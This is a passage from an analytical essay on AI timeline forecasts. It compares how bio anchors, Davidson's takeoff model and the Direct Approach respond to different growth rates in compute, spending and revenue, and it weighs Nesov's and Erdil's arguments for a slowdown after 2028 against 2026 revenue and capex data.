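| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, slowest | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The "fastest" and "slowest" rows use the most and least favourable plausible values of every input. Hadshar treats the range between them as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. Inputs from the tournament's experts gave similar results, except that the experts' fastest inputs gave a 51% chance by 2050, slightly above Cotra's own figure.

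Spending accounts for more of the change than any other input. At the superforecasters' rate, the cost of the largest training run rises from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. On Cotra's curve, it reaches nearly $200 billion by then, about 650 times as much (2.8 OOM). The gap in price-performance in 2050 is about 40-fold (1.6 OOM). Faster software progress seems to have offset little of these gaps. When Hadshar made the software forecasts 1.7 times slower, the results hardly changed, probably because Cotra's model limits the total gain from better algorithms and gets close to that limit at either speed.

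Cotra worked backwards from what a company could raise in 2040, while many superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Five of the eight forecasters in one team used outdated data on hardware prices.

Several of these inputs soon proved wrong. The forecast of $35 million for 2024 was too low even for 2023, when the largest run cost an estimated $61 million. Computation was also cheaper in 2023 than the superforecasters' 90% interval allowed for 2024. If training costs have since grown 3.5x a year, the largest run passed their 2050 figure of $300 million during 2024. The long doubling times will take decades to test fully. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's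 172 questions, all short-term, now have known outcomes.

The 2090 median is therefore useful for measuring how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but it is a poor forecast. The superforecasters themselves expected TAI to come even later. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year.

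### Faster growth in Davidson's model

According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements of recent growth into Davidson's Full Takeoff Model in 2025. The result was full automation in about 2030, compared with about 2040 in the original interactive version.

In the original version, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year. Crox raised this to about 12x, with training compute growing 4x to 5x and algorithms improving 3x. Scott Alexander's article in Astral Codex Ten puts the observed rate at 10.7x, from 3.6x growth in compute and 3x in software. It also gives 3.6x as the total growth Cotra and Davidson expected, but this looks like a slip, since 3.6x is its figure for observed growth in compute alone. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.3x.

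Alexander attributes the 2030 date to the new growth figures, but Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute to work out how much more AI would need to reach 100%.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
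|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Observed growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Correcting the growth rates alone moves the date by about five years, and lowering the requirement alone moves it by eight. The 2.5% estimate is much less certain than the growth rates because nobody had measured that share directly.

Crox's overall estimate of 2030 is later than late 2028 because it allows for slower scenarios. In the most conservative one, AI could automate only 1% of research tasks in 2024, software improves 1.5x a year, and growth in training compute falls to 1.5x a year in the early 2030s. Full automation arrives around 2035. Even with this severe slowdown, full automation still comes earlier than in Davidson's original version, mainly because the requirement is ten times lower and AI starts from a higher level.

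### Which assumption caused the error

Algorithmic progress was Cotra's largest single error and the one Alexander mostly blames, but it accounts for only a little over half of the total. Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 sum to about 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, while the observed rates in Alexander's article sum to 1.03. Algorithmic progress accounts for 0.36 of the difference and training compute for the other 0.32.

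Alexander also argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to present-day forecasts. A rough calculation supports a weaker version of this. At Cotra's rates, effective compute grows by about 9 OOM between 2025 and her median date of 2050. The same growth takes until 2037 if only algorithmic progress is corrected, until 2038 if only training compute is corrected, and until 2033 if both are. These dates ignore the ceilings in her model. Her limit on algorithmic gains would also have to rise, or the faster rate would reach it sooner.

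*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the main problem is instead the compute requirement, which it calls the hard part of the forecast and says Cotra got seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the requirement mattered little, because Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Crox's figures support the critic over Alexander, at least for Davidson's model.

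The growth rate also affects how much the requirement matters. An error of one OOM in the requirement moves the date by almost three years at Cotra's growth rate of 0.35 OOM a year, but by ten months at today's rate of 1.18 OOM a year. If growth slows after 2030, the date will again become more sensitive to such errors.

### Four paths after 2030

The next table uses the delay formula to show how long after the start of 2030 a milestone arrives if effective compute is 1, 3 or 6 OOM short of the requirement at that point. Until 2030, training compute grows 5x a year, the current rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, and algorithms improve 3x a year. In the two slowdown rows, training compute grows 1.5x a year from 2030.

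| Path after 2030 | Growth of effective compute (OOM a year) | 1 OOM short | 3 OOM short | 6 OOM short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 1.18 | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Compute slows, software does not | 0.65 | 1.5 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Both slow in proportion | 0.30 | 3.4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Compute stops growing, software does not slow | 0.48 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 13 years |

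A complete halt in compute growth delays the milestone less than a slowdown in both compute and software. With 3 OOM to go, the milestone arrives in 2036 if compute stops growing but software progress doesn't slow, and in 2040 if both slow down. The assumed link between compute and software can therefore affect the forecast date more than whether compute growth slows or stops.

If software depends on compute and compute stops growing, the proportional rule gives no date at all, because software stops improving too. That is too pessimistic, since researchers could still run experiments on the chips they have. In the ideas equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If algorithms are improving 3x a year when compute stops growing, and research labour stays constant, the wait is

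years = (10^(βR) − 1) / (β × ln 3)

R is again the shortfall in OOM, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to experiments, is 1, the team's ratio of λ to β implies a β of about 1.05. Closing a shortfall of one OOM then takes 9 years, and closing one of three OOM takes about 1,200 years. With a β of 0.32, the value in the AI Futures Model, those times fall to 3 and 23 years. These two values of β are hard to tell apart using data from a period of steady growth, because such growth depends on the ratio of λ to β rather than on β alone.

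The starting figures matter less. On the 5x trend from GPT-4, the largest run at the start of 2030 would use about 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of known training runs is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 gives about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, which changes the forecast dates by only a few months on most of these paths.

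The software rate has a somewhat larger effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, which come to about 2.8x, 3x and 4x a year. Using 4x instead of 3x shortens the wait for 3 OOMs in the second row from 4.6 to 3.9 years.

The date of the slowdown can matter as much as its severity. For a fixed requirement, each year by which the slowdown comes earlier adds

g1/g2 − 1 years

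to the arrival date, where g1 is the growth rate before the slowdown and g2 the rate after it. This comes to about 0.8 years if only compute slows and about 3 years if software slows in proportion. The supply forecasts suggest that the slowdown could begin around 2028. Starting it then moves the 3 OOM milestone from 2034 to 2036 if only compute slows, and from 2040 to 2046 if both do.

### How much of the forecast lies beyond the slowdown

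A slowdown in compute growth changes only the part of a forecast that falls after the slowdown begins, so its effect depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the amount of compute that might be required. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that developers will reach the required amount by 2030, and another gives a 20% chance. Both spread their remaining probability evenly over the next six orders of magnitude of compute.

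| Forecast | Trend continues | Compute slows, software does not | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% by 2030: median | before 2030 | before 2030 | before 2030 |
| 60% by 2030: 80th percentile | mid-2032 | mid-2034 | early 2040 |
| 20% by 2030: median | late 2031 | mid-2033 | mid-2037 |
| 20% by 2030: 80th percentile | late 2033 | late 2036 | early 2045 |

The two forecasters agree about every growth rate, but the first forecaster's median does not move on any path, while the second's moves by almost six years. Someone who looks only at the medians could conclude that a slowdown is irrelevant in one case and very important in the other.

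The published models differ in how much a slowdown after 2030 would change their forecasts. Cotra's 2020 inputs gave only an 8% chance of enough compute by 2030, so nearly all of her distribution depended on growth rates in later decades, and using the superforecasters' inputs could move her median by 40 years. The current version of the Direct Approach gives a 57% chance of enough compute by 2030, so a slowdown that began that year would not change its median of 2029.

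The Direct Approach's median forecast has moved from after 2030 to before it. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that an earlier set of default inputs gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the median is now 2029, with an 85% chance by 2050. Epoch AI made other changes to the model in 2023 and early 2024, so the higher growth estimates may not explain the full seven-year shift.

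Its late dates are still very spread out. The 10th percentile is 2025, four years before the median, and the 90th is 2084, 55 years after it. The simulations in the late tail combine high requirements with slow growth or low ceilings, and small changes in growth can move their dates by decades.

### Why fixed growth rates make a model overconfident

Cotra gave the compute requirement a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude but used single values for the growth rates within each hypothesis. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that using single values made the model overconfident. He thought inputs such as the halving time of compute prices should be "distributions that change over time".

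Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to shortfalls of 1, 3 and 6 OOM, and uses one growth rate of 0.71 OOM a year, the average of the first three paths in the four-path table. The possible waits after 2030 are then 1.4, 4.2 and 8.5 years. If the forecaster instead of the average uses each of the three paths' growth rates, weighted equally, there are nine possible waits, from about ten months to 20 years. The median is 4.6 years, close to the earlier 4.2, but the longest wait is more than twice as long as before.

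The range extends mostly towards later dates because the wait is the remaining OOM divided by the growth rate. With 3 OOM to go, raising growth from 0.71 to 1.18 OOM a year shortens the wait by less than two years, while lowering it to 0.30 adds nearly six. A forecast that uses the average growth rate therefore underestimates the average wait. In this example it gives 4.7 years, while the average over all nine cases is 6.4.

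*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made a similar criticism, arguing that uncertainty in the growth rates, together with slower hardware progress, would make Cotra's distribution wider and later. A reader replied that extra uncertainty should also raise the probability of TAI before 2030, since growth might turn out faster than expected. The reader's point mattered more for the 2020s, because software improved much faster than Cotra had assumed.

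Hobbhahn also changed several of Cotra's inputs. He lowered the compute that TAI would need relative to the human brain, gave less weight to the requirements based on evolution and the genome, and assumed algorithmic efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He expected slightly slower hardware progress than Cotra. His version gave a median of about 2036, compared with about 2052 for hers.

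His model still used single growth rates. To account for the uncertainty this left out, and for wars, pandemics and other disruptions, he put more weight on late dates in his personal forecast, which had a median of about 2041. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier and withdrawn his objection to Cotra's hardware forecast. He had been looking at 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers were getting much faster gains from lower precision and specialised circuits.

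Epoch AI's Direct Approach partly answers Hobbhahn's criticism, because it draws its growth rates from ranges. But each simulation keeps the same rates throughout, and growth slows only as it nears a ceiling. So no run can include a shortage of lithography machines that halves growth in 2028 and eases in 2033.

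## The dispute over a plateau, slower growth or a continued exponential

Forecasters who agree that compute can't keep growing at its current pace disagree about what comes next. Vladimir Nesov expects spending on the largest training systems to almost stop growing unless AI becomes a huge commercial success. Ege Erdil expects growth to fade over decades. Others think AI will bring in enough revenue, and automate enough work, to fund its own expansion.

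### Nesov: spending stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* starts from the size and cost of the largest AI training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a system that could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to reach 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, about 160 times as many, or growth of 3.55x a year. The cost of the largest system was rising 2.35x a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to about $25 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by 2030.

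If spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. Growth of 3.55x for the six years from 2022 to 2028 multiplies compute by 2,000. Repeating that at the slower rate takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

which gives Nesov's date of about 2050. The arithmetic is right, but the date depends heavily on the 1.4x. At 1.49x, Epoch AI's latest estimate for price-performance, the wait is 19 years, and at 1.3x it is 29.

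The near-term part of the projection has been accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second.

Nesov also expected the second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because developers will have used up the natural text. One common type of model would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) when using the $140 billion system, but developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times. Epoch AI is less worried, at least until 2030, because developers can also train on images, video and AI-generated text.

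### The argument over chip production

A commenter on Nesov's post thought 1.4x was too low. The commenter calculated growth from the supply side, as Dean did for AI 2027, and expected chip production to grow 1.3x a year and computing power per unit of chip area 1.2x. Together these give about 1.56x.

Nesov first considered whether falling chip prices could explain the gap. If Nvidia's profit margin disappeared, a training system might cost 60% less, but that one-off gain would save less than three of the 22 years.

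Nesov and the commenter came closer to agreement when Nesov allowed spending to grow a little. The largest telecom projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. By 2025 the biggest technology companies could each invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Assuming similar growth for AI, and two years of investment per training system, Nesov estimated that a system would cost $840 billion in 2050. Spending would then grow about 1.1x a year, which raises compute growth to 1.55x a year and brings the date forward to 2045. The commenter agreed that this was plausible.

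The agreement only weakly supports 1.55x, since the commenter wondered whether the estimates for chip production and efficiency were too optimistic. Another commenter objected that chip research would level off along with chip spending, which could almost stop hardware progress. Nesov replied that chip advances take many years, so research funded in the 2020s might still improve chips in the 2030s.

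Nesov predicted a painful contraction in spending in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower level, rather than steady growth of 1.1x. If he is right, a model that uses the average rate would overestimate compute in the years just after the slowdown begins.

### Erdil: each doubling takes longer

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) forecast when AI will be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. He estimated that wages for this work total about $20 trillion a year worldwide and asked when AI revenue would reach that level, using Nvidia's revenue as the measure. It would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, but centuries if it kept growing by the same amount, about $20 billion in annualised revenue every quarter.

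Erdil chose a curve between these two, on which the growth rate falls about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.43 (1/0.7) times as long as the one before. In the long run, revenue grows roughly with the square of time and never plateaus.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, or $463 billion at an annual rate, for the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was about double the $57.0 billion it reported a year earlier. On Erdil's curve, the next five doublings take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.1 and 5.8 years, and annual revenue reaches $20 trillion in early 2046. If revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach that level in early 2032, about 14 years sooner.

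From today's starting point, a slowdown doesn't necessarily give multi-decade timelines. If growth falls only 15% per doubling, revenue reaches $20 trillion in early 2036. Erdil had written that the exact figure of 30% was not essential, because any slowdown would still give multi-decade timelines.

He had a separate reason for a median of about 20 years. If the price-performance of chips keeps improving, $10 trillion a year would by then buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, by his estimate of how much a brain computes. A hardware slowdown would therefore delay his date too.

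### The same starting point for each view

The table shows when compute would have grown another 2,000-fold from Nesov's $140 billion system in 2028, assuming that a dollar buys 1.4x more computation each year. The third row also assumes that training spending follows the same curve as revenue, which Erdil did not claim.

| Growth in spending on the largest system | Another 2,000x by | Cost of the system by then |
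|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | $140 billion |
| 1.1x a year | 2045 | $750 billion |
| 2.35x a year at first, falling 30% per doubling | 2040 | $5 trillion |
| 2.35x a year throughout | 2034 | $33 trillion |

Even the spending in the third row far exceeds every output-share ceiling in Cotra's model and the Direct Approach. In the last row, one training system would cost more than a quarter of today's world output. Spending could grow that much only if AI had already made the economy far larger.

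### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) is the most detailed argument that growth can continue for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI looked for anything that would stop current trends before 2030, including shortages of data, electricity, chips and money, and found no clear obstacle. The largest training clusters would cost about $200 billion each. Epoch AI thought developers could justify this expense because their revenue was growing about 3x a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

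Investment was its largest uncertainty. The spending plans it examined supported growth only until 2028, and growth in the last two years depended on AI continuing to improve enough to attract investment.

The finding doesn't cover the 2030s, because Epoch AI tested only whether each input could keep growing until 2030. The hardware cost of a leading cluster has been growing 1.9x a year. Five more years at that rate would raise it from $200 billion in 2030 to $5 trillion in 2035, about a sixth of current American output. Epoch AI extrapolates a trend unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, and this cost is such a reason for the 2030s.

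The argument for later years therefore depends on AI changing the economy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that if the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps tripling every year, it will match the current world economy in about six years. The paper doesn't treat this as a forecast, but concludes that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

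Revenue on that scale could pay for more chips, but lead times and the supply of lithography machines would still limit growth unless AI also helped build factories and equipment. The argument therefore depends on the feedback from automation that Davidson's model and *GATE* include.

### Revenue in 2026

Revenue has grown faster than either sceptic's argument suggests. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

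Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. An earlier OpenAI figure of $70 billion used a method closer to Anthropic's, which counts everything customers pay through cloud companies, including the share those companies keep.

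These figures matter because Nesov's projection applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success. In the comments, Nesov suggested that if AI doesn't get much better, the winning companies might settle at around $100 billion a year, roughly what today's technology giants earn from products that are mildly useful to everyone. Anthropic is already close to that, two years before the projected slowdown. Its growth makes a stall at the end of the decade less likely, though it doesn't disprove the 1.4x figure.

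Anthropic's recent revenue growth has been uneven. Its annualised revenue reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, was about $71 billion at the end of September, a pace of 1.7x a year. October's growth, if it continued, would be nearly 5x a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth slowed in the third quarter and is likely to pick up in the fourth. Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

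Erdil also argued that revenue per chip had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. If its computing power was growing 5x a year, its revenue per unit of compute more than doubled. The increase for the whole industry was probably smaller, because Anthropic was taking business from a larger rival.

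### Chip sales and capital spending in 2026

Nvidia's sales rule out the slowest of Erdil's extrapolations, in which annualised revenue grows by $20 billion every quarter. That rate would have added $80 billion over the past year, but Nvidia added $235 billion.

They are less informative about his preferred curve. Revenue grew 20% in the latest quarter, about the average for the year, while the curve implied a slowdown to about 17%, a difference too small to show whether the curve is right. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this includes an extra week. Without it, growth would be only about 4%. Companies often forecast cautiously, though, and Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. At its present costs, $390 billion would pay for more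 than three years of production, so Nvidia evidently expects to sell much more.

Capital spending data give Erdil more support. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports estimates from the research firm TrendForce in which spending by nine large cloud companies grows 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60% in 2027. The continuous growth rate therefore falls by about a third over slightly less than one doubling, a little faster than on Erdil's curve. But the 2027 figure is a forecast, and TrendForce has already raised it from 50%.

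The biggest spenders also have less cash left. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% to $62 billion over the past twelve months. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

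However, these companies are already spending on the scale that Nesov expected to be difficult later. Amazon alone plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026. A $770 billion system, paid for over two years, would cost $385 billion a year, less than twice that. Most of Amazon's budget doesn't go to a single training system, but a $770 billion system no longer looks impossible for 2030.

### Evidence about the date of the break

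Most of this evidence concerns when growth will slow. Strong revenue and rising investment plans make a slowdown in 2027 less likely, while falling free cash flow makes one harder to postpone for many years. None of these shows whether compute will grow 1.1x or 2x a year after the slowdown.

Anthropic's long-term contracts show that it expects to need a great deal of compute in the 2030s, but not whether the amount will still be growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and the rest later. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. From that level, the contracts it has already signed would let its spending grow about 1.5x a year until 2030. This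 is a minimum, because Anthropic will probably sign more.

Contracts could also make the eventual slowdown more abrupt. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time. If demand weakened, spending would continue until contracts ended or Anthropic could no longer pay, and then fall. Anthropic's margins are already thin. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that extra computing capacity turned a second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss.

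A slowdown in compute growth may also take time to show in AI progress. A commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs. Steady AI progress in 2030 would therefore be poor evidence that compute growth had continued.

### Evidence about growth afterwards

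Nesov and Erdil both based their estimates of growth after the break on what happened after the dot-com boom. According to Erdil, internet companies' revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, then grew by at most two more doublings over the next 25 years after adjusting for inflation, or about 1.06x a year. Nesov compared the largest investment projects and got about the same rate.

The internet boom supports Erdil's claim that rapid growth can end, but it fits Nesov's near-plateau better than the gradual curve Erdil used to estimate when that would happen. If growth had slowed by 30% with every doubling, it would have fallen to about 3% of its original rate after ten doublings. Instead, by Erdil's account, growth averaged a doubling every year for a decade, and the growth rate then dropped about tenfold.

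The internet industry is also only one example, and AI could differ from it in the most important respect, its source of revenue. Internet companies sold advertising, goods and software to people whose own productivity grew slowly. AI that could do most remote work would compete for the $20 trillion a year that people earn from that work.

### Why recent growth can't reveal a ceiling

A quantity heading for a ceiling grows almost exponentially while it is far below that ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 1% of the ceiling the rate is only 1% below its original value.

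You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The table starts from that figure and compares revenue ceilings of $2 trillion and $20 trillion, assuming that revenue would grow 3.5x a year without a ceiling.

| Year | Revenue with a $2 trillion ceiling | Growth | Revenue with a $20 trillion ceiling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.2 trillion | | $0.2 trillion | |
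| 2027 | $0.56 trillion | 2.8x | $0.68 trillion | 3.4x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 2.1x | $2.2 trillion | 3.2x |
| 2029 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4x | $6.0 trillion | 2.7x |

The two curves differ by only 7% in 2025 when traced backwards. They are still hard to tell apart in 2027 because actual annual growth has varied between 3x and more than 4x. Revenue would probably not distinguish them until 2028, even though one curve's ceiling is ten times as high as the other's.

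Actual revenue growth may also come in several waves, so one slowdown would not show that revenue had reached its ceiling. You and Bye note that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold around the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. They suggest that coding agents may have caused a similar burst in 2026. Part of such a burst is diffusion, as more people start using existing AI capabilities, and that part fades after a few years. The rest comes from AI becoming more capable. If each improvement opens a new market, revenue growth can speed up again after revenue appears to level off.

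### Automation decides most of the dispute

The three positions are closer than they look from their growth rates alone. Nesov projects a near-plateau on the assumption that reasoning training doesn't produce broadly useful new abilities and no other transformative advance arrives. Nesov didn't particularly expect this, but couldn't confidently rule it out. Erdil considers it quite plausible that automation will eventually make the whole economy grow much faster, but only after AI has automated much of it. People who expect continued exponential growth mostly think automation will have large effects sooner.

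Their main disagreement is therefore about when AI will automate enough work to pay for more chips and help make them. Erdil argued that AI research would not be much easier to automate than remote work in general, and that shortages of experiment compute and data would limit the gains. METR's finding that AI help has probably sped up Anthropic's progress is evidence against his first claim. It provides little evidence on whether these shortages would limit the gains, because Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly.

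A sensible forecast of compute growth has to account for automation. A spending plateau in 2032 would be hard to explain if AI could do most remote work by 2031. A plateau is much more likely if AI still can't do that work in 2040, because investors will probably have had years of disappointing returns by then.

Models with a fixed compute curve assume the same growth whether AI succeeds early or disappoints, so they probably give too little compute to simulations in which it succeeds early and too much to those in which it disappoints. Correcting this would spread the later dates further apart. A forecaster who believes in Nesov's plateau should therefore apply it mainly to the simulations in which AI has automated little by 2030.
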